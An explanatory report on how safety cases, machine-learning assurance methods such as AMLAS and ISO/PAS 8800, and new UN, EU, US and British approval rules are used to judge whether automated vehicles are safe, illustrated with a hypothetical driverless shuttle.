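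*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's *safety determination lifecycle*, which is organised around repeated releases. During development, engineers are supposed to build safety into the design. Before a release, the company uses simulation, test driving and the record of earlier versions to predict whether the new version will be safe enough. After the release, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road.

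Waymo checks its safety case through a *case credibility assessment*. From the top down, it justifies each criterion for acceptable risk and shows that the criteria are sufficient together. From the bottom up, it shows that the evidence is rigorous and covers the right situations. It also checks that staff work in the way the case describes. The case consists of tables in ordinary language, with one column for limitations and another for counter-arguments. The counter-arguments column must list alternatives to Waymo's approach and the company's reasons for rejecting them.

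*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria that form the branches of the safety case. One compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark, and another covers improper stops and stranded vehicles. For each release, the people responsible for each method report their results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can attach conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage or a city-by-city introduction.

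Waymo has not published the numerical targets that go with the criteria, so outsiders know what it measures but not what would count as failing. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme by reviewing policies and interviewing staff, and confirmed that the programme follows an industry guideline and an international standard. The audit is reassuring about the process, but Favarò and colleagues themselves caution in the 2023 paper that well-made arguments do not imply a good driving system. Tesla has disclosed less. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla tests new software silently in customers' cars, and notes that the company gives no information about the safety argument for letting that software drive.

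### How an assessor reads a case

At each step of the argument, the assessor asks whether the claim could be false even if everything supporting it were true. Claim 2 could be, because the collision figures come from a simulator and nothing in the case shows that the simulator is accurate. The designers need to add a claim that it is accurate, supported by a comparison of simulated and real runs.

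Claim 2a has a different gap. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a miss show only that the shuttle misses fewer than 1 in 100 dummies. That limit is 200 times too high to support a figure of 1 in 20,000. The designers could run the detection software on recordings of 60,000 pedestrians. If it missed none, the evidence would be about strong enough, provided the recordings resemble conditions on the shuttle's route.

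The assessor also looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a record of the shuttle passing a parked van at 18 km/h. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. For instance, if all the dummies on the test track were adult-sized and stood upright, the tests provide little evidence about children or people in wheelchairs.

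Good evidence can also come from tests of a different version of the shuttle from the one the town will receive. Each test report should identify the software version and the parts fitted, so that the assessor can compare the two. If the braking tests predate the switch to cheaper brake pads, they no longer support claim 2b, which is also now false. The assessor should also check that the detection software was tested in the compressed version that runs on the shuttle's computer.

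*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each doubt about a safety argument, with fields for the claim it affects, why it matters, who reviewed it, how the developer responded and what risk remains. This makes it harder to lose track of a doubt between drafts.

Language models can produce defeaters in bulk, but many need to be more specific. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* draws on 171 of them and rates one as reasonably specific about what was doubtful and where, but generic about why. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a safety case for Baidu's Apollo driving system. It objected that the operational test logs might not support two of the claims if the logs were not comprehensive. The same objection applies to any test log, and a useful one would identify a condition that the logs leave out, such as driving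 in fog.

### A documented review from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public account of such a review. The paper examines a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for an AI model, but assessors of vehicles could use much the same procedure.

Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with the developer. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then worked out what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, built its own model of the system, and analysed four ways in which the system could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters for every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also searched for counter-examples and checked whether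 the cited evidence supported the claims.

Finally, the reviewers wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against relying on the original case. A counter-case for the shuttle would be an argument that it injures more people than a bus with a driver, and would probably start from claim 3. Designers have to answer the doubts in a counter-case both individually and in combination, whereas they can answer a loose list of doubts one at a time.

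Weighing the evidence formally was less productive. For each result, two reviewers considered how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". The estimates were highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Barrett and colleagues suggest weighing evidence this way only if time permits.

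Barrett and colleagues advise authors to define the harm that the case covers, describe the system and its surroundings, and state how long the case remains valid and what would invalidate it. If some evidence is confidential, the authors should at least disclose that it exists and explain its role in the argument. Reviewers should ask the authors which parts of the case are weakest, ideally after forming their own view. Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the missing information themselves. They note that if reviewers had closer contact with authors, they could reject an incomplete case early and ask for the rest before spending more time on it.

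The team considers its method a success, but one of its members, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the framework it used. An independent review of the same case by a second team would show how much the findings depend on the reviewers.

### The risk of arguing towards a conclusion

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases for this confirmation bias. According to Hawkins's summary of her criticisms, developers also often write the safety case after the design is finished, too late to influence it, or treat it as paperwork.

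The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* and found that it had missed the key dangers.

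This happened even though the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is evidence of safety, but the aircraft had also aged by 30 years, and Haddon-Cave (2017) lists ignoring age among the failings of military safety cases at the time.

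Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. *MASSC*, a manual from Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, now has a chapter on common pitfalls. Haddon-Cave's list of failings also includes "audits of process only", which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo.

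One remedy is to have people other than the designers write and challenge the case. At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, the methods' owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Hawkins has the author look for and deal with possible objections to each layer of claims before adding the next, and independent reviewers later examine the result. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser. Independence achieves little if reviewers lack the time or knowledge to find problems, or the standing to insist on changes.

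Developers can also state their doubts openly, as Waymo does in a column for counter-arguments. An assessor can easily spot an empty column, but a developer can also fill it with weak objections and dismiss each one. The assessor should therefore ask whether any entry has ever changed the design or the tests.

Measurable indicators leave less room for this, provided the company sets its targets before it sees the results, as Waymo says it does. Claim 3 of the shuttle's case assumes that 1 in 2,000 encounters is unfamiliar, or about 15 a month at 1,000 encounters a day. If the shuttle records 60 in its first month, the assumption is wrong, and the town finds out centuries sooner than it would by counting injuries. But the indicator doesn't test the other half of the claim, the engineer's guess about how often an unfamiliar encounter ends in a serious injury.

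### Do safety cases improve safety?

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three researchers work at the University of York, which has promoted safety cases since the 1990s, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

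The Nimrod inquiry offers some support. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. His judgement was informed, but it concerns a single accident and he made it with hindsight.

Testing directly whether safety cases make systems safer would be expensive. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no company is likely to develop the same vehicle twice, once with a safety case and once without. The test would also have to compare writing a safety case with other uses of the same money. If the shuttle's safety case takes an engineer six months, the engineer could instead spend that time checking the detection software against recordings of pedestrians.

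Habli and colleagues propose studying how safety cases affect the way engineers work. Writing a safety case may help engineers understand their system better. If so, a tool that writes the case for them could remove that benefit, even if it produces a tidier document.

A smaller experiment could at least measure whether safety cases help assessors. Researchers could plant errors in the shuttle's documents, such as the changed brake pads and the unvalidated simulator, and give the documents to twenty teams of assessors, half of which would also get a safety case. They could then compare how many errors the two groups found to see whether the safety case had helped or had merely made the shuttle look safer.

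## How can parts that learn from data be assessed?

The shuttle's safety case depends on its pedestrian detector, a neural network. It turns a picture into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the millions of numbers used in this calculation, called weights, until the answers match the labels on a collection of pictures.

For ordinary software, an assessor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, "Brake if an obstacle is closer than 12 metres" corresponds to a few lines of code, each with its own tests. If a test fails, a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it.

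Nobody can fully specify the requirement "detect pedestrians", because pedestrians include a child under an umbrella and two people carrying a wardrobe. Developers also can't trace the requirement to specific parts of the detector, since no particular weight deals with umbrellas. When the detector fails a test, they usually add pictures and retrain it, which can change its answers to pictures it used to get right.

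Developers often use the training data in place of a requirement. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) see the appeal of this but point out that it works badly for rare events, which include most accidents. Their method, AMLAS, is the University of York's procedure for learned components. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case.

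### From a hazard to a number

At the scoping stage, the designers decide what the detector must contribute to the safety of the whole shuttle. For the hazard of an undetected pedestrian, they have already set a detection distance of 12 metres and accepted one miss in 100,000 trips. If a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path on one trip in five, the detector can miss at most one pedestrian in 20,000.

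In the second stage, they translate this into something they can measure in the network's output. The limit applies to people, but the detector judges single pictures. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second. At 20 km/h, the shuttle gets seven pictures between 12 metres and 8 metres, the last point at which it can stop in time. To avoid braking for shadows, it brakes only if the detector finds a person in at least four of the seven. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar majority vote as an example.

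The share of pictures the detector may get wrong then depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are scattered at random, it can miss about 3.5% of pictures and still meet the limit. If a person missed in one picture is missed in all seven, it can miss only 0.005%. Two detectors with the same average accuracy can therefore differ enormously in safety:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
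| People tested, with seven pictures each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pictures missed | 700 of 70,000 | 700 of 70,000 |
| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Where the misses fall | At random | On every picture of 100 wheelchair users |
| Pedestrians for whom the shuttle fails to brake | About 1 in 3 million | 1 in 100 |

Real misses tend to cluster, as detector B's do, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show the same coat, pose and shadow. The requirement should therefore limit how often the detector misses the same person in four or more of the seven pictures. It should also set separate limits for children, wheelchair users and people on crutches, because misses in a small group barely affect the overall average.

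The designers also need a limit on false alarms, because a detector that reports a person in every picture would never miss anyone but would keep the shuttle from ever leaving the station.

### Data, training and testing

The third stage sets requirements for the data under four headings. *Relevance* means the pictures resemble what the shuttle's camera will record, so they have to be taken from the right height. *Completeness* means they cover the operational design domain, including low sun and half-hidden people. *Accuracy* means the labels are correct. In one medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. *Balance* concerns how often each kind of case appears. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of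 the training data came from men.

A complete data set soon becomes unmanageable because it must cover every combination of conditions. Eight kinds of pedestrian, five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five degrees of concealment make 800 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can't cover them all, and ask them to identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues don't state how many pictures a combination needs, so the developer and the assessor have to agree on the number.

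The developers train the detector on one set of pictures and test it themselves on a second. A third set, used for verification, is kept hidden from them. If they saw the pictures the detector fails on, they could train it to handle just those pictures correctly without fixing the underlying weakness.

During training, the fourth stage, the developers log their decisions. An important decision is the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a person. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so an assessor should ask who chose it and why.

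In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers test the finished model on the hidden pictures, concentrating on difficult combinations. They can sometimes use mathematical proof as well. Researchers have proved that a network advising drones on how to avoid collisions gives consistent alerts. For models that interpret camera images, the available proofs typically show that the answer stays the same if each pixel changes by less than some small amount. Hawkins and colleagues concede that this is little evidence of how a model will perform in rain.

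In the last stage, engineers install the detector in the shuttle and test the two together. They list the errors they expect and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. For example, people don't vanish, so if the detector briefly loses someone it has already detected, the shuttle can treat the person as still there. This would protect the man who bends down to tie his shoe. The shuttle also has to check that the assumptions behind the training, such as daylight, still hold.

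### Finding the hazards that come from perception

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Molloy and McDermid (2022) knew of no analysis method for deriving a learned component's requirements from the system's hazards, so they adapted HAZOP to do it in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They look for cases where the machine's internal picture of its surroundings differs dangerously from reality. The software that makes driving decisions has nothing to check that picture against, so it can follow its rules correctly and still cause a collision.

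They reinterpreted the guide words for perception and dropped "before" and "after". "No" means an overlooked object and "other than" means a wrong classification, as when a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for objects that appear and disappear or change category from one image to the next. In the Tempe crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded the record of her movement each time. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

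For the shuttle, analysts applying "other than" might consider the detector labelling a wheelchair user as a cyclist. The shuttle would then predict that the person will be out of the way in a second, and it would not slow down.

Molloy and McDermid tried the method on a system that keeps a car in its lane. Their tables describe the consequences in detail, but nearly every row lists "incorrect interpretation of camera data" among the causes. A designer can't tell from this which pictures to collect. The tables also leave out the resulting safety requirements, which AMLAS needs as input.

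*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) looks for causes in the development process. Qi, Dong and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts and found that nearly all analysed only the system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, also treats the developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe. In their example, a program learns emergency braking by trial and error, guided by a score for good behaviour. One unsafe action by a developer is writing an incomplete scoring rule, which could teach the program to brake badly. On the shuttle project, an equivalent would be approving a training set that includes no one on crutches.

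DeepSTPA also analyses the network layer by layer. It finds, for example, that a layer may scan the picture too coarsely and lose detail. This level of analysis seems less useful to an assessor, because developers would normally discover such a problem by testing. Some of the resulting requirements, such as "apply data augmentation techniques", are standard practice and too vague to test.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but the evidence is their own rating of "comprehensively" for DeepSTPA and "partially" for STPA. They also rate DeepSTPA's cost as high but don't report the working hours. Analysing the developers' decisions is still worth adopting, and a team could do it without the layers.

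### A completed safety case in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component, published with the software and 185 gigabytes of data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar detects an object on a collision course, and a network with about 7.5 million weights classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. The conditions are easy, with a straight country road, clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, following AMLAS took 34 documents and other items of evidence.

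A second network acts as a filter against false alarms. It compresses each picture and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the picture probably differs from the training data, and SMIRK does not brake. A separate team tested the detector on 208,884 pictures that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
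| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per picture within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The limit in the last row should be 1% of runs, not 3%, because the written requirement is that 99% of runs contain no more than one miss. SMIRK with the filter therefore fails on repeated misses, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement. The detector alone fails on false alarms, so neither version meets all the requirements as written.

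The filter raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The test pictures showed three simulated people, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, and nearly all of the increase involved the worker, who was missed 54 times without the filter and 2,600 times with it. The filter had learned from pictures of three people in casual and business clothes, so the worker probably looked unlike anyone in its training data. Children were the most difficult group for the detector, as Borg and colleagues point out, but few of the filter's extra misses involved them.

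SMIRK also has a rule of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the filter rejects somebody in one picture, SMIRK ignores that person from then on. A single error can therefore lead to the repeated misses that the requirement was meant to limit.

The whole system did better in tests on 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and a slight variation of each. It braked every time, including for the construction worker. In the original 25, it avoided all but two collisions, both with pedestrians who started no more than 20 metres ahead. By the rule of three, though, 50 encounters are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that SMIRK fails to brake in less than 6% of encounters.

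Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in AMLAS, not from an estimate of acceptable risk, and checked that it worked in their simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control, because SMIRK assists a driver who can still brake, and unnecessary braking as almost impossible to control. These ratings make it reasonable to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, but the same trade would be dangerous for the driverless shuttle.

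### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers any "item or element that utilises one or more AI models" (quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?*, 2025). Manufacturers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that they first have to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new specification. The shuttle's brake valve would stay under ISO 26262, and the pedestrian detector would come under ISO/PAS 8800.

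The manufacturer then derives safety requirements for the learned part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources:

- what the part is supposed to do
- the safety requirements that the wider system assigns to it
- a definition of the inputs it may receive
- the safety properties expected of AI
- safety analyses of the AI system
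- weaknesses that come to light in operation

Because of the last source, the manufacturer has to revise the requirements after launch, so the process repeats. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the specification also calls for monitoring in operation and for managing the risk from inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's filter is one attempt to manage that risk, and its results show that such a safeguard needs its own safety analysis.

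Werling and colleagues, who described BMW's traffic-jam system, observe that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the code to the data and tools. They also point out that it starts from error rates for the learned part, which somebody must already have derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. In their view, existing standards do not provide this derivation for systems that let the driver look away. The shuttle's designers would therefore have to work out their figure of 1 in 20,000 before they could apply the specification. An assessor should check that derivation first, because a detector can meet every later requirement and still be held to the wrong error rate.

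The specification also has limited coverage of language models, which carmakers have begun to put into vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the specification's solutions incomplete for these models. The specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what people actually want.

### One model from camera to steering

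AMLAS and the adapted HAZOP work best when the detector is a separate part whose output somebody can check. Some newer driving systems have no such part. In a vision-language-action model, one network takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving commands and a commentary in ordinary language.

If the shuttle used such a model, there would be no list of detected pedestrians to compare with those actually present. The commentary might mention a pedestrian, but it is another output of the same network and doesn't prove that the shuttle braked because of the pedestrian. The limit of 1 in 20,000 could apply only to the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

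A model that combines detection and driving is harder to test than a separate detector. Engineers can run a separate detector on recordings of 60,000 pedestrians. They can also use recordings to check whether a combined model starts to brake, but once the model steers or slows differently from the vehicle that made the recording, the pictures no longer show what its camera would see. Testing it further requires a simulator that generates realistic camera pictures, and testers trust that part of simulation least.

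In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) address a different danger, that of the vehicle obeying a bad instruction. For example, a passenger might tell it to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. They propose two reusable argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation. Developers use one to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones, since a vehicle that refuses everything is useless. Both patterns break the argument down by situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing, because whether an instruction is safe can depend on the situation.

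Yu and colleagues apply the patterns to SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the argument does not come close to supporting it. They develop the branches about instructions, which depend on the claim that SimLingo processes camera information properly. For example, whether it is safe to reverse depends on whether the model has detected a person behind the car. They do not report how often the model fails to detect people or follows dangerous instructions, and all the driving takes place in the simulator.

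They leave other matters for later work, including ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicts between the model's visual input and its instructions, and the handling of uncertainty. Their procedure tells developers to search the system's documents for evidence that supports each claim, but not for evidence against it. This risks the confirmation bias that Leveson criticises in safety cases.

For now, a more practical approach is to add a simple independent guard, such as a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for anything solid in its path, regardless of the model's output. Under AMLAS, designers can relax the requirements on a learned component if other parts provide backup. If the guard stops the shuttle for 99 of every 100 people the model fails to brake for, the model may fail for 1 person in 200 instead of 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, the developers could show this with 600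 encounters without a failure instead of 60,000. However, the 99% has to hold for the people the model misses, who may also be the hardest for a scanner to detect. The guard would also stop the shuttle for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

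## What must a developer show to get a system approved?

The shuttle can't carry passengers until the law allows it on the road, however good its safety case is. In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells the first vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator steps in afterwards. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted requirements for automated driving that countries with either system can use.

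### Two UN texts with different dates

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted twice that day because its members belong to two treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 treaty took part in one vote and unanimously accepted the rules, which became UN Regulation No. 185. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the same rules to a 1998 treaty as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

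Which treaty applies makes a large difference to a manufacturer. If Germany and Japan both apply Regulation No. 185, Japan has to accept the German authority's approval of the shuttle under that regulation. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the agreement's regulations as non-binding templates that each country can adopt through its own lawmaking.

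Sources give conflicting dates for when the two texts take effect, partly because each text does so in a different way. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the committee for the 1998 agreement established the global regulation by vote in June. The regulation places no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the agreement is expected to start that process or explain in writing why it cannot adopt the text.

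UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations started the six-month objection period on 30 July. Unless enough countries object to block it, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or opted out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from the June vote, but only the objection period began around then.

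Authorities will probably have to start work without agreed guidance. A document explaining how to interpret both texts may go to a vote in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). National rules may also go further than the common text. In UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative describes a national regulation that is based on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

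### What the manufacturer submits and what the authority checks

Both texts apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that hand control back to a driver when they leave it. Neither sets a maximum crash rate. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

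The assessment covers the company as well as the vehicle. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, explains that the manufacturer must run a safety management system from development through service, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. An auditor at the shuttle's manufacturer could pick one change, such as the cheaper brake pads, and trace it through the files. If the purchasing department approved the pads and nobody told the safety engineers, the auditor has found a fault in the company that could lead to other unsafe changes.

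The manufacturer also submits its safety case, with a description of the operational design domain that covers geography, road types, weather and lighting. The approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, but countries that adopt the global text can appoint a different kind of assessor.

The reviewer judges the case against a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver used in the studies of Waymo's crashes. It is also harder to measure, since police records don't list the crashes of careful drivers separately. A manufacturer could use a model of such a driver instead, but the result depends on what the model includes.

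Suppose a child steps out beside a parked van, 5 metres ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle reacts in half a second and hits the child at 15 km/h. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes three quarters of a second to react would hit the child at 18 km/h. The shuttle would therefore look better than the driver if the driver model covered only reactions. But a careful driver would have slowed down beside the van and probably not hit the child at all. An assessor should check that the model includes this anticipation.

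Some of the requirements are impossible to meet literally. Sidley quotes one from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No test can show that a vehicle will never cause a collision, so the safety case has to show only that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

In April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed a practical reading of the clause about causing collisions. SAE's *ADS* (2026) would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision during its road tests or the authority's tests. If the automated system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how the final version deals with the problem. This gives the authority something definite to ask for, although it depends on the manufacturer's own diagnosis being right.

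Under the draft that Sidley describes, authorities also evaluate whether a simulator or track was suitable for producing the developer's evidence, and may ask for a demonstration, an audit or more tests. For the shuttle, a demonstration on the track would show that the simulated camera detects dummies 2 metres too early.

### What a few confirmatory tests can show

The authority then runs its own tests or has a testing body run them. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of the UN Regulation, would have assessors choose scenarios based on the system's features, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. They could run some scenarios in a simulator, within the limits of what it can reproduce.

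These tests are too few to establish that a vehicle is safe. If the shuttle passes 20 runs, the developer can use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it fails in fewer than 15% of such situations. But one run can refute a claim. If the developer claims in the safety case that the shuttle detects every pedestrian from 12 metres, and at dusk it detects a dummy in a wheelchair from only 9 metres, the designers have to correct the case or the shuttle.

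The authority therefore learns most from situations the manufacturer did not prepare for. A second SAE proposal would state explicitly that an authority may identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. The manufacturer and the assessor would agree on the test procedure, but the assessor could decide which variations to require. Without such variations, a company could tune its vehicle to a known list of tests.

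The rules still have gaps. In autumn 2026, Britain reported that some requirements in the UN Regulation have no matching assessment instructions and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of international vehicle rules. As a result, two authorities could check the same requirement differently, or one could leave it unchecked, and other countries would still have to recognise both approvals.

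Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It noted that people can see little of how these models reach decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that regulators identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need special requirements, before amending the text. Manufacturers are already developing such systems, so authorities may have to judge them before regulators finish this work.

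It is also unsettled who should submit the evidence, since many carmakers will buy a driving system from a supplier instead of developing one. Britain has examined whether an authority could approve the system separately, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle that uses it. But one of the two companies might withhold information from the other, legal responsibility could become unclear, and the requirements are hard to divide between them. For example, the shuttle's detector needs to find pedestrians from 12 metres only because the brakes need 8 metres to stop it, so a system approved for one vehicle could be unsafe in a heavier one.

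### Reports after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must store data for this purpose.

The European Commission is studying which measurements can be used to detect danger before people get hurt. In research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a randomly chosen crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, ranking them by distance to the vehicle ahead correctly rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and ranking them by time to collision does so about 83% of the time. These measurements are useful for comparing fleets, but they would produce many false alarms if used to test individual trips, because crashes are rare. The records come from human drivers, so the figures may differ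 for driverless cars.

Software updates make it harder to keep approvals up to date. Under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, software relevant to approval has an identification number, which helps an authority tell whether a vehicle still has the version it assessed. The Netherlands has suggested going further for AI, with an audited management system covering data, training, testing and changes. Developers would then not need a new approval for every updated model, but the audit could not show whether an updated pedestrian detector had become worse at detecting wheelchair users.

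### The EU, the United States and Britain

The EU, American and British arrangements differ most in when somebody outside the company has to be convinced:

| Rules | Who judges | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | Before sale, then in service | Audits, safety case, manufacturer's tests, confirmatory tests, in-service reports |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority, with help from a technical service | Before sale, then in service | Manufacturer's safety documents, audits, tests on track and road, in-service reports |
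| US federal rules | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | NHTSA mostly acts once vehicles are on the road | Self-certification, then crash reports and defect investigations |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | Before use, then in service | Evidence of safe and lawful driving, with details still to be settled |

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers three uses: vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking. The shuttle belongs to the second group. Its manufacturer must describe how the shuttle works and how it responds to faults, and state that it is free from unreasonable risk. The tests have to cover ordinary traffic, critical situations such as low sun blinding a camera, and component failures. Even after approval, the shuttle may need separate permission for its route, because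 member states keep the right to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic.

The regulation also forbids the shuttle's remote operator to drive it. If the shuttle has stopped across the ambulance entrance, however, the operator may ask it to move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The designers therefore can't rely on a person to take over in every difficult situation. They have to show that the shuttle can still move safely after whatever made it stop, or that somebody can reach it quickly.

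The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that approval under these rules counts as small-series approval, which limits how many vehicles of a type can enter service each year. The limit also protects the public, because a fault in a few hundred vehicles can hurt fewer people than the same fault in a million.

Interpreting the regulation has taken years. The European Commission (2025) published its first guidance in early 2024. It added guidance on safety management and remote operation a year later, and then on the authorities' own tests and the operational design domain. If the UN guidance takes as long to develop, the first approvals under Regulation No. 185 may vary considerably between countries.

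In the United States, federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A brake standard can do this by setting a stopping distance. "Free from unreasonable risk" is much harder to turn into such a standard, and Sidley considers the country almost certain not to copy the UN text into its regulations. No federal standard covers how well an automated system must drive. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the existing standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect.

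This lets companies introduce new systems sooner, and NHTSA can judge them by their crashes, but somebody may have to be hurt before the regulator learns of a fault. Some states add an earlier check, as California does with its permits. NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, work zones and remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period will end no earlier than 31 July 2027, so companies will not have the finished guidance before then.

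Britain's act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval. The act adds its own processes for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising vehicles in use.

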